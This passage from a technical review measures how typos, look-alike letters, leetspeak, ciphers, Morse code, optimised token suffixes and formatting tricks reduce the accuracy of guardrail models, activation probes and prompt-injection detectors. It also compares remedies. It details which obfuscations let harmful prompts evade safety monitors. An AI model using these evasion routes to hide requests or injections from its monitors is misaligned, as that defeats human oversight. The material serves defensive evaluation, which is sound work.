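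Embedding distance is therefore a weak predictor of how much an obfuscated prompt will reduce a detector's accuracy. The direction in which the embedding moves matters at least as much, and altered spelling may move prompts in a consistent direction that random noise doesn't reproduce. The default threshold was also unreliable even when AUROC was stable. At that threshold, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them on the reasoning models.

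### Look-alike letters at rising rates

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested a version of RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, that was trained to recognise machine-written text. They replaced a growing share of letters with visually identical ones from other alphabets and counted how many machine-written texts the detector then labelled as human.

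| Letters replaced | Average replacements per text | Texts missed | Mean detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.981 |
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% | 0.584 |

Each text's score probably dropped sharply from near one to near zero at a different substitution rate, rather than all the scores declining gradually together. If every text the detector still caught had kept a score of 0.98 and every missed text had scored zero, the mean at 20% substitution would be 0.58, very close to the measured 0.59. The other rates match about as well. On this reading, about 13% of texts had dropped by the 5% rate, another 19% by 10%, another 8% by 15%, and almost none after that.

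A shortage of letters or intact words to change does not explain why the detector still caught the remaining 59% of texts. The number of replacements kept rising in proportion to the rate. If replacements fall at random, a five-letter word has a 67% chance of containing at least one at the 20% rate and an 83% chance at 30%. Half of the five-letter words still intact at 20% would have been altered by 30%, yet the share of texts missed did not change.

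A more likely explanation is that the detector had stopped using the words. *SilverSpeak* (Creo and Pudasaini, 2024) examined the embeddings of ArguGPT, another detector built on RoBERTa. Human and machine texts formed separate clusters before the attack. With 10% of characters replaced, both fell into a third cluster, away from the originals. Once a text is in such a cluster, further replacements may leave it there, and its label will depend little on whether a human or a machine wrote it.

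If that also happened in Creanga and Dinu's detector, the 59% isn't evidence that it could still tell machine text from human text. The curve covers only machine-written texts, so it can't show whether the detector would have flagged 59% of altered human texts as well. The detector already labeled text as machine-written too often, flagging 76.3% of unaltered abstracts by human scientists. Raising its threshold to 0.9999 removed those false positives but reduced recall on unaltered machine text to 1.2%.

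Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, show that altering only the machine text when testing a detector can give misleading results. They inserted zero-width characters into both human and machine texts and scored them with a perplexity-based detector. The detector separated altered machine text from clean human text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996 (up from 0.752 before the attack), but its AUROC was 0.576 when the human text was also altered. A threshold that flagged 1% of clean human documents flagged 98% of altered human documents. Across nine detectors and two collections of text, 31 combinations of detector and attack showed a significant gain in AUROC when only the machine text was altered, and none did when both were.

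Evidence of machine authorship remained in the texts after the substitutions. When Creanga and Dinu mapped the look-alike characters back to Latin letters before classification, the share of texts missed at 20% substitution fell from 41% to 2%.

Creo and Pudasaini ran a similar series on seven detectors, but the resulting curves had other shapes. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 when the detector's labels are unrelated to the true labels. The results for three of the detectors on news articles are below.

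| Detector | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Every replaceable letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguGPT | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ghostbuster | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| DetectGPT | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

ArguGPT failed completely at the mildest level, mostly because it classified everything as human. Creanga and Dinu's detector is built on the same architecture but missed only 13% of texts at that level, so neither the architecture nor the kind of obfuscation determines how performance changes as perturbation increases. Ghostbuster, which feeds word probabilities from weaker language models into a linear classifier, declined gradually.

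DetectGPT scored better with 15% look-alike letter substitution than on unaltered text. At low substitution rates it labelled most texts as human, and at high rates it labelled most as machine-written. In between, scores fell on both sides of its threshold, with some texts on the correct side. Testing only at 15% would therefore suggest that look-alike letters improve this detector.

### Fifteen guardrails under typos, disguises and ciphers

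Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested fifteen guardrail language models on 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 safe ones. Thirteen were purpose-built guardrails, including models from the Granite Guardian, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma families. The other two were versions of the general model Mistral with different instructions.

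The changes varied in extent. Typos altered each keyword once, by deleting, inserting, replacing or swapping letters. Camouflage changed each keyword more, for instance by removing its vowels or putting spaces between its letters. Ciphers encoded the letters of the entire prompt. Bassani and Sanchez also rewrote the harmful requests by hand using euphemisms, which changes the wording but leaves the spelling normal.

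The table gives results for three of the guardrails. In each cell, the first figure is the share of harmful prompts missed and the second is the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged.

| Change | "plants" becomes | Granite Guardian 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B | MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | plants | 0% / 1% | 1% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
| One letter replaced per keyword | plsnts | 1% / 27% | 13% / 2% | 28% / 0% |
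| Spaces inside keywords | p l a n t s | 0% / 1% | 3% / 0% | 34% / 0% |
| Vowels removed from keywords | plnts | 1% / 59% | 22% / 2% | 50% / 1% |
| Leetspeak keywords | pl4nt5 | 0% / 92% | 10% / 21% | 23% / 13% |
| ROT13 cipher, whole prompt | cynagf | 4% / 95% | 74% / 3% | 100% / 0% |
| Morse code, whole prompt | .--. .-.. .- -. - ... | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The four Granite Guardian models performed best on harmful prompts, missing at most 4% under any typo or camouflage. But they also flagged between 92% and 99% of safe prompts with leetspeak keywords, so their high recall on leetspeak mostly reflects a response to the leetspeak itself. With spaced-out keywords, the two 8B Granite models missed no more than 1% of harmful prompts and flagged no more than 1% of safe ones, so they could still tell the two groups apart, at least on requests this blatant.

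None of the fifteen guardrails could read Morse code. Twelve missed at least 99% of the harmful prompts written in it, and the other three flagged at least 94% of the safe ones. More recent guardrails also struggle with encoded text. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 of them and found that encrypted instructions hurt their performance more than any other attack strategy it tried.

Each row of the table is a different kind of change, so the rows don't form a single scale from typos to ciphers. Llama Guard 3 8B and MD-Judge both missed slightly fewer prompts in leetspeak than with a single wrong letter per keyword, although leetspeak looks like the heavier change. Part of that difference may be chance, because with 100 prompts a measured miss rate of 13% is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 21%. Both models may also be more likely to flag any leetspeak, since their false-positive rates rose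 too.

Mild changes also get more harmful prompts past a detector when the attacker can try several types. No single type of typo got more than 13% of harmful prompts past Llama Guard 3 8B, but 20% got past when the attacker could choose the most effective type for each prompt. For MD-Judge, the share rose from 34% with the most effective single type to 47% when the attacker could choose.

One series in the study increases the strength of a single kind of change. Bassani and Sanchez used GCG, a method that searches for a string of tokens to append to a prompt, against the guardrails themselves. On average, the fifteen guardrails missed 7% of harmful prompts with no added tokens, 45% with one, 78% with two and 96% with four. Granite Guardian 3.1 2B's miss rate rose from 1% to 8%, 40% and 93% over the same steps, while Llama Guard 2's rose from 8% to 97% with a single token. These are worst-case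 figures because the search optimised each string to defeat the detector, and random typos of the same length would raise miss rates much less.

### Predicting heavy strengths from mild ones

An operator who tested Creanga and Dinu's detector only on plain text and at 5% substitution, then extrapolated in a straight line, would predict miss rates of 26% at 10% substitution, 39% at 15%, 52% at 20% and 78% at 30%. The measured rates were 32%, 40%, 41% and 41%, so the prediction is too low at 10% and 15% and far too high at 20% and 30%. This plateau is somewhat reassuring only if the detector still flags altered attacks more often than altered benign text, which a mild test can't establish.

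An abrupt drop in performance is more dangerous than a gradual one if it happens beyond the perturbation level tested. ArguGPT collapsed somewhere below 5% substitution, so a test at 5% would have exposed the problem. Granite Guardian 3.1 2B missed only 8% of prompts with one optimised token, which might seem acceptable, but missed 93% with four. Ghostbuster declined more gradually. It lost a third of its score at 5% substitution, so few operators would expect it to hold up at 20%.

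Fitting a more flexible curve to the mild results doesn't solve the problem. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) studies SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in a prompt to disrupt any attack it contains. As the number of altered characters grew, the attacks' success rate closely fitted an exponential decline towards a floor (R² above 0.9). But the starting height, speed of decline and floor all depended on the target model, the attack and the type of alteration, so each combination needed its own fit. Mild levels also reveal less about the floor than about the other two parameters. In Creanga and Dinu's data, misses rose faster between 5% and 10% substitution than between zero and 5%, whereas an exponential approach to a plateau would have slowed.

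False-positive rates can also stay flat and then jump as noise increases. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested a detector of manipulated images on harmless images with random noise. A threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate on clean images gave 4.8% and 4.5% at the two milder noise levels, then 17.5% when the noise was four times stronger. This was an image detector, so the result shows only that such a pattern can occur.

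Testing can stop at the point where the target model can no longer read the prompt, but that point depends on more than the share of characters changed. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) found that language models cope well when a tokeniser splits ordinary words in odd places, but that their performance drops sharply when inserted noise characters merge with the original letters into the same tokens. Two prompts with equal numbers of added characters could therefore differ greatly in how readable they are, so the heaviest strength worth testing has to be found separately for each kind of obfuscation and each target model.

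## Activation probes trained on some typos and tested on more

One published experiment comes close to training on mild obfuscation and testing on heavy obfuscation, though it uses ordinary typing errors. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained an activation probe on prompts with a random mix of one to four small errors and tested it on prompts with up to five. This training recovered about 70% of the recall that a probe trained on clean text lost because of the errors. Most of the test errors also occurred in training, so the result is better evidence about new combinations of familiar errors than about heavier obfuscation in general.

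### The probes and the errors

The probes use final-layer activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The simplest is a linear classifier that reads only the marker token closing the user's message. The data are 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets, and about a third of the prompts are malicious. Based on the listed dataset sizes, only about 6% of the malicious prompts come from collections of jailbreaks or plainly harmful requests. Nearly all the other malicious prompts are prompt injections.

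David and colleagues split the data into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. On clean prompts, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and a recall of 97.4% at a 1% false-positive rate. They then applied a combination of up to five errors to every test prompt. The last column below shows which of these errors were also in the augmented probe's training data.

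| Error | "Can I water the plants today?" | In the augmented training? |
|---|---|---|
| Question mark becomes a full stop | today. | Yes |
| Neighbouring-key typo in the last word | todsy | Yes |
| Neighbouring-key typo at least three words earlier | wster | No |
| Capital letter just before punctuation | todaY? | Yes |
| Final full stop added or removed | (needs a different ending) | Yes |

Not every error fits every message, and the average prompt received 3.3 character changes. Recall fell to 85.4%, so the share of attacks missed rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. AUROC fell only to 0.9925. David and colleagues also added errors to benign prompts and reset the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at 1% on altered text, so further recalibration can't recover the lost 12 points of recall.

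The typos hardly changed the median score in either class, but they lowered the scores of 5% of malicious prompts by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The typos did not target particular words. David and colleagues cite earlier work by Yu and colleagues in which altering harmful keywords specifically reduced probe accuracy from about 95% to about 80%.

The altered prompts were still readable. David and colleagues collected three models' responses to clean and altered versions of 100 prompts, and a language model judged that the models had understood the same request in 94.6% of pairs. Some of the altered prompts had typos in every second word. The original labels should therefore still be mostly correct, though this is less certain for heavy leetspeak or encodings.

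### Why errors near the end matter most

A transformer computes each token's activation from the token itself and, through attention, from the tokens before it. A typo directly changes the input at its own position. Later positions receive the change only through attention, mixed with information from other earlier tokens. Positions before the typo don't change.

David and colleagues measured how typos change activations in the open models Llama, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Replacing one letter with its keyboard neighbour rotated the activation at the altered token by 43° to 56° on average and left its length almost unchanged. About ten tokens later, the rotation was below 15% of its original size. The measurements exclude typos that change the number of tokens, such as those that make the tokeniser split a word into more pieces.

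A linear probe's score is *w·x* + *b*, where *x* is the activation and *w* and *b* are learned. If an error rotates *x* by an angle θ without changing its length *R*, then *x* moves a distance of 2*R* sin(θ/2), and the score changes by at most that distance times the length of *w*. The next table gives the angles David and colleagues measured at the probe's position. The last column gives the upper limit on the score change, calculated from each angle, in units of *R* times the length of *w*.

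| Change | Tokens before the readout | Angle at the readout | Largest possible change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | 0.06 |
| Neighbouring-key typo | 10 | 4.7° | 0.08 |
| Question mark to full stop | 1 | 7.9° | 0.14 |
| Question mark to slash | 1 | 26.4° | 0.46 |
| A different prompt | – | 34.6° | 0.59 |

The actual change in score may be much smaller because only movement along *w* affects the score, as Tsatsos's results on related models illustrate. The lost recall shows that typos do move some prompts along *w*, but we can't predict how many from the angles alone.

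Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, a blog post from the three researchers' employer, claims that a typo moves a prompt's representation further than the gap between two unrelated prompts. But it measures the typo's effect at the altered token and the gap at the readout, where most of the measured changes from typos were far smaller. Very short prompts are an exception because every word is close to the readout at the end. Misspelling "France" in a one-line question about its capital turned the activation at the readout by 44.2°.

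More severe errors had larger effects that faded at about the same relative rate. Changing a question mark to a slash turned the activation at that position 2.4 times as far as changing it to a full stop, but the two decay curves nearly overlapped. The effects of separate typos accumulated. With two typos 15 or 25 tokens apart, the disturbance after the second settled at 1.8 to 2.0 times what the first alone would have caused.

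For a probe that reads one position, the strength of an alteration depends on how many errors there are, how severe each one is, and how far they are from that position. The share of characters changed does not account for distance.

### Probes that pool over positions

Some probes combine information from many tokens. David and colleagues took the designs for these probes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting cyber misuse. A mean probe averages the scores of the tokens. An MLP probe does the same after passing each activation through a small neural network. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. A MultiMax probe has several scoring functions and adds up the highest token score from each.

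David and colleagues tested these probes on the bundle and on a much heavier alteration, a neighbouring-key typo in every second word. The figures are percentage-point changes in recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Probe | Tokens read | Bundle near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Closing marker | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Mean | Last 16 | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| MLP | All | −0.3 | −16.8 |
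| Attention | All | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax | All | −0.5 | −3.9 |

About three errors near the end reduced the linear probe's recall more than typos in half the words did. If strength is measured by the share of characters changed, this probe therefore appears to cope better with heavier alteration. The MLP probe lost the least recall on the bundle and by far the most on the widespread typos, so an operator who chose a probe by its results on the bundle would have picked the worst one for the heavier condition.

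Averaging token scores fails when typos are widespread because their effects add up. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each typo lowers the score of its own token by 4. Three typos lower the average by 0.12, while fifty lower it by 2. The maximum score stays the same as long as the highest-scoring token is unaltered, and an attention probe can give more weight to clean tokens.

An MLP that read only the closing marker lost 12.5 points on the bundle, about the same as the linear probe, so a more complex classifier at the same position didn't help. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, found a similar pattern with jailbreak templates, which surround a harmful request with other text. Probes trained on clean prompts and read at the final token detected about 95% of plain harmful requests on three models, but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside templates. Making the probe's hidden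 layer sixteen times wider raised detection by 5.8 points on one model, barely changed it on another and lowered it by 7.9 points on the third.

Doda then ran the same probes at earlier positions. Token matching located the original request in 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks, and in all 279 the probe detected it at the request's own tokens. The result doesn't cover requests whose spelling has changed, because token matching can't locate them. Taking the maximum score over all tokens caught every jailbreak but also flagged every benign prompt in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. David and colleagues' MultiMax probe kept a usable false-positive rate, probably because they trained it on whole messages, whereas Doda's probes had learned only from final tokens.

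Pooling can also fail when prompts are much longer than those in training. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, many close to a million tokens. Their attention probe missed 87.9% of the attacks because the surrounding text diluted the harmful part. A MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts cut the attention probe's misses to 1.3% but took 22 times as much compute.

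Pooling can do worse than reading the last token, even without a change in length. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) found that, in a model that takes both images and text, averaging over all tokens did clearly worse than reading only the last one.

### Training on one to four errors

In the augmentation experiment, David and colleagues kept the linear probe at the closing marker and altered both the benign and malicious training prompts. They used four types of error: a typo in the last word, an early capital, an added or removed final full stop, and substituted closing punctuation. Each type had a 50% chance of being selected for a prompt, and at least one was always selected.

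This leaves fifteen equally likely combinations. Four contain one error, six contain two, four contain three and one contains all four, for an average of 2.1 errors per prompt. The test bundle averaged 3.3, so the increase is smaller than a jump from one error to five. With about 134,750 training prompts in each fold, roughly 9,000 would have been assigned all four errors, so training included a small share of prompts from the heavy end of the test range.

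The typo earlier in the message is the only error in the bundle that doesn't belong to a trained family. It is the same kind of error as the last-word typo, and it should have a weaker effect because it is farther from the readout. Training also included a harsher error than any in the bundle, a slash in place of the final punctuation mark. Two of the three punctuation substitutions used the slash, which had caused the largest rotation in the earlier measurements.

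| Test prompts | Augmented probe's recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Clean | 97.5% |
| Question mark to full stop | 98.0% |
| Question mark to slash | 96.6% |
| Typo in last word | 95.7% |
| Final full stop added or removed | 95.5% |
| Early capital | 95.5% |
| Full stop to slash | 93.8% |
| Full bundle | 93.8% |

Recall on the bundle rose from 85.4% to 93.8%, recovering 8.4 of the 12 lost points. Recall on clean prompts barely changed, even though every training prompt had at least one error assigned to it. Recall is still 3.7 points lower on altered prompts than on clean ones. An early capital alone, an error included in training, lowers recall by 2.0 points. Combining the errors and adding the untrained typo lowers it by another 1.7 points.

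The geometry may explain why combining errors lowers the probe's performance so little. If two errors move the activation by *d*₁ and *d*₂, and their effects roughly add, the score changes by *w·d*₁ + *w·d*₂. If a linear probe has learned to keep each term near zero, their sum will also be small, though the remainders accumulate. This reasoning doesn't extend to an unfamiliar kind of obfuscation, such as leetspeak, which may move activations in a direction that the probe never learned to ignore. *BASIS* offers some parallel evidence, because its probes transferred to a combined attack, among other injection types, though the variation is in wording, not spelling.

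The experiment doesn't include a probe trained on the full bundle, so it can't show how much of the remaining gap is a failure to generalise. David and colleagues also don't report trying the augmented probe on typos in every second word, which would have been a much stronger test of transfer from mild to heavy obfuscation.

Results at one heavier level also cannot show how performance declines as alteration increases. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports a graded test of probes that judge whether statements are true. The probes' AUROC fell consistently as the statements became less familiar to the model, as measured by perplexity. Probes for malicious prompts may decline in the same way.

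### Reading after a fixed suffix

The effect of a typo fades with distance, so David and colleagues also tried probing further from the message. They appended a neutral instruction of about 30 tokens, which asks the model to reflect on the message and answer carefully, and probed the activation at the end of that instruction.

While reading a prompt, a language model caches intermediate results for each token, known as keys and values. The system reuses this cache by adding the suffix to it, taking the probe's reading and discarding the suffix's entries. The model writes its reply from the original cache, so the suffix doesn't affect the answer. *Prefix Probing* (2025) explains that, for a related detector, the extra computation grows with the length of the added text and depends little on the length of the prompt.

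A linear probe retrained at the new position had a recall of 99.3% on clean prompts and 98.7% on the bundle. This 0.6-point loss is about a sixth of the loss that remained after augmentation. Distance is only part of the cause, because putting the suffix in a separate system message left roughly half as much rotation as putting the same text inside the user's message.

Moving the readout may also change what the probe detects. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models represent harmfulness at the last token of an instruction and refusal at the template tokens that follow. A probe that reads after the message could therefore depend partly on whether the model is about to refuse, which typos can also affect. Among 294 pairs of responses to malicious prompts, 15 changed from refusal to compliance when the prompt contained errors, and 12 became more conservative.

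### When the data source also changes

In all the results so far, David and colleagues' probes were trained and tested on prompts from the same 29 datasets. In a harder test, they trained on 28 datasets and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. Seven of the datasets contain both attacks and benign prompts, so a threshold can be set to give a 1% false-positive rate. The table shows the linear probe's recall on these seven, with the threshold reset for every condition.

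| Held-out dataset | Clean | Bundle | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard | 93.5% | 85.4% | 76.7% |
| Jailbreak Classification | 82.4% | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 44.8% | 43.6% | 32.4% |
| Deepset | 34.0% | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Qualifire | 14.4% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| BIPIA | 2.4% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| AgentDojo | 0.5% | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Mean | 38.9% | 35.4% | 33.6% |

Changing the data source lowered recall far more than the typos did, cutting the average on clean prompts from 97.4% to 38.9%. The bundle then lowered average recall by only 3.5 points, but this figure is misleading because recall can't fall much where the probe already catches almost nothing. On the two datasets where the probe still worked well, the bundle lowered recall by 8.1 and 11.2 points. The larger drop was on Jailbreak Classification, the only one of the seven that David and colleagues classify as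 a jailbreak dataset.

The lowest figures are also unreliable. AgentDojo has only about 50 benign prompts, so its 1% threshold depends on a single score. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged 99.6% of prompts in one dataset of benign conversations about using software tools, which suggests it relied partly on topic or format.

The suffix raised average recall on clean prompts from unfamiliar datasets to 47.2%. The bundle then reduced it by 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 points without the suffix. In both cases, the probe lost about a tenth of the attacks it had been catching. The suffix therefore improved detection overall, but its near-complete protection against typos on familiar data did not carry over. David and colleagues report no such test for the augmented probe.

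Even the benefit on clean text depends on the model and the wording of the suffix. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested suffixes on nine held-out datasets containing attacks, using the same Llama model and newer Qwen and Gemma models. A neutral suffix lowered average recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 9.1 points on Llama but raised it by 4.7 on Qwen and 17.3 on Gemma. A suffix asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign raised recall by 19.6 points on Llama, 4.5 on Qwen and 24.2 on Gemma. They didn't test these suffixes with typos.

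### Benefits and costs of the remedies

The losses below are in percentage points of recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The attention probe is an example of changing the probe's architecture.

| Remedy | Loss on bundle | Loss on widespread typos | Recall on new datasets, clean → bundle | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 6.9 | 38.9% → 35.4% | None |
| Attention probe | 0.5 | 3.8 | 46.3% → 47.7% | Replacing the probe and reading every token |
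| Augmentation | 3.7 | Not reported | Not reported | Choosing errors in advance and retraining |
| Fixed suffix | 0.6 | Not reported | 47.2% → 42.7% | Retraining and about 30 extra tokens per request |

Augmentation requires no extra computation once the probe is in use, and Zenity Labs recommends it for operators who can't change anything else. But the developer has to guess which errors to include, and the experiment tested the probe on errors very similar to those in its training data.

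The suffix needs no such guess. For a single request, it added less than 4 milliseconds of processing on an A100, a data-centre chip. With 32 requests processed together, it added 71 milliseconds for the shortest prompts (an increase of about a third) and 135 milliseconds for the longest (about 3%). It also used 3.75 MB of memory per request.

The evidence for handling alterations spread throughout a message is strongest for attention and MultiMax probes, since David and colleagues tested both on such alterations and found losses below 4 points. Using either one requires rebuilding the monitoring system to read every token, and the results from Kramár and colleagues are a reason to test it on long prompts first. Combining a pooled probe with augmentation and a suffix might reduce the losses further, but David and colleagues leave that to future work.

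## Prompt-injection detectors on held-out character obfuscation

Shire and Kim, who built *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors on deliberate disguises, whereas David and colleagues used typing errors. One of their test sets contains 405 prompt injections disguised with leetspeak, look-alike letters or zero-width characters. The detectors that Shire and Kim trained caught nearly all of these, but the training data had included all three kinds of disguise. The same detectors also flagged about four in five harmless prompts about security that were written in an unfamiliar format.

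### Training data and test sets

The main collection has 35,000 prompts, of which 27,093 are for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for testing. Slightly more than half are attacks. About half of the attacks come from three public datasets, and Shire and Kim used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to generate the rest by paraphrasing existing attacks. The benign prompts come mostly from four public sets of instructions and conversations, and GPT-4o-mini reworded every benign prompt.

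Separate test sets isolate different changes to the input.

| Test set | Prompts | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated | 405 attacks | Spelling |
| Structural shift | 999 attacks, 999 benign | Format |
| Domain shift | 1,000 attacks, 1,000 benign | Subject: medicine, law, finance or code |
| Hard-benign | 1,472 benign | Harmless prompts about security, such as a request to explain prompt injection |

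Shire and Kim trained the word-count classifier, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3 on the main collection. They also tested two ready-made injection detectors, one from ProtectAI and one from deepset called DeBERTa-PI, and two broader safety classifiers from Meta, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 1B. The results below use a threshold of 0.5 for the three detectors they trained and the default setting for the others.

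### Recall on the obfuscated attacks

The next table compares recall on the 405 obfuscated attacks with recall on all attacks in the ordinary test set. For the three trained detectors, recall on the ordinary set is calculated from their reported false-positive rates and F1 scores. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks.

| Detector | Ordinary test attacks | Obfuscated attacks |
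|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| DistilBERT | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 90.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.9% | 32.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 42.0% | 48.4% |

Obfuscation made little difference to the trained detectors, and three of the other four did better on obfuscated attacks than on ordinary ones. Prompt Guard 2 missed two-thirds of the obfuscated attacks, but it missed nearly as large a share of the ordinary ones, so obfuscation explains little of its failure. The comparison is imperfect because the paper doesn't report recall on the same 405 attacks in plain spelling, and those attacks may have been easier than average.

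The word-count classifier caught 96.5% of the attacks even though it treats "w4ter" and "water" as unrelated words, which suggests that the test was easy. The leetspeak alters only keywords, so the rest of each attack stays readable, and the classifier may have learned common altered words from its training data. Neither advantage would help much against obfuscation that changed every word in a new way.

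These results belong on the diagonal of the train-by-test table described earlier, where the training and test obfuscation match. Shire and Kim didn't vary the strength of the obfuscation, so their results can't show whether recall would fall under heavier obfuscation, as it did for Creanga and Dinu's detector.

The paper also pools its results for the three kinds of obfuscation (leetspeak, look-alike letters and zero-width characters), so we don't know how well any detector handled each kind. DistilBERT missed only about five of the 405 attacks, so it can't have a serious weakness on any kind that makes up a large share of the set. ProtectAI's detector missed about 38. If there were 135 attacks of each kind and all the misses were on one kind, its recall on that kind would be 72%.

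The set has no benign prompts, so the detectors could also have scored well just by flagging odd spelling. Odd spelling is easy to detect, since Zychlinski and Kainan found a very large difference in characters per token between leetspeak and plain prompts.

### JSON, padding and authoritative prefixes

Shire and Kim built the structural-shift set by reformatting each of 333 attacks and 333 harmless prompts in three ways. The examples here are invented. The last column gives DeBERTa-v3's false-positive rate on the harmless prompts.

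| Change | "How often should I water tomatoes?" becomes | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| JSON wrapping | {"text": "How often should I water tomatoes?"} | 71.9% |
| Padding | The question with a passage about gardening around it | 79.6% |
| Authoritative prefix | "Official system notice: handle the following request. How often should I water tomatoes?" | 91.8% |

JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data, so the wrapping imitates the output of a software tool. The padding imitates a document that an assistant has retrieved. The prefix imitates an instruction from whoever runs the system, and it caused the most false alarms in all five training runs.

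The real harmless prompts weren't about tomatoes. They came from the hard-benign set, whose security vocabulary already caused many false alarms.

| Detector | False positives on hard-benign prompts | False positives after reformatting |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 40.9% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 38.3% | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 80.4% | 100% |
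| Prompt Guard 2 | 15.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.0% | 22.2% |

The middle column covers all 1,472 hard-benign prompts, and the paper doesn't give a separate rate for the 333 that were later reformatted. If those 333 are typical, the new formats roughly doubled the trained detectors' false-positive rates.

These false alarms probably occur because the added text resembles attacks in the training data. About a tenth of the attacks hide instructions in the inputs or outputs of software tools, while most benign examples are ordinary questions and instructions. A detector can therefore learn to associate tool formats with attacks. In the word-count classifier, "tool", "system" and "instructions" all have large positive weights, so an official-sounding prefix can raise the score of any prompt. The neural detectors may have learned similar associations, but Shire and Kim didn't examine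 their internal features.

Even hand-written rules produce this kind of error. Shire and Kim's rules, which looked for phrases typical of attacks, caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test set but flagged 22.9% of the hard-benign prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that false alarms also rose with the number of suspicious words on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words common in injections. A Granite guardrail flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Language models trained to resist injections can have the same problem. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that a single trigger token increased their refusals of harmless requests by up to 50%.

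If a new format raises the scores of both attacks and harmless prompts, recall stays high but false alarms increase. This would explain why Shire and Kim describe structural shift mainly as a failure on harmless prompts. However, they don't report recall for the reformatted attacks, so their paper doesn't show whether the detectors still caught them.

Padding could well lower recall. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) surrounded injected instructions with either a coherent harmless document or neutral filler of the same length. ProtectAI's detector gave them an average score of 0.600 with 600 characters of filler, but 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text. Length alone therefore can't explain the lower score, and an attack inside a normal-looking document may be much harder to detect than the same attack in filler.

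### False alarms on ordinary tool output

The harmless prompts in the structural-shift set have both security vocabulary and an unusual format, and either could cause false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* provides evidence about format alone by running detectors on harmless records and confirmations from simulated software tools, such as a message that a password had been updated. ProtectAI's detector flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 66.9% of the tool outputs in one collection of JSON records.

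Changing the format back also helped. In another simulated environment, the tools returned records in YAML, which labels each value with a key. Removing the keys cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and left its recall at about 74%. But PIGuard was still a poor detector for such data, catching only 3.0% of the attacks when the threshold was reset to allow 1% false positives.

DeBERTa-PI's 100% false-positive rate on the reformatted prompts is weak evidence that formatting causes false alarms, because *Passing the Test You Trained On* found that the detector also flagged every harmless passage from software documentation. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on injections inside documents and tool responses, flagged none of the harmless YAML outputs and 0.7% of the JSON ones. False alarms on structured text are therefore avoidable, but Horizon-Labs's training data may not be the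 reason it had fewer, since detectors differ in many other ways.

### Adding harmless prompts to the training data

Shire and Kim tried to reduce the false alarms by adding 419 harmless prompts with security vocabulary to the training data. The results differed greatly between the two parts of the hard-benign set, 600 prompts written for the benchmark and 872 from public collections.

| Detector | Written for the benchmark, before → after | Public collections, before → after |
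|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |

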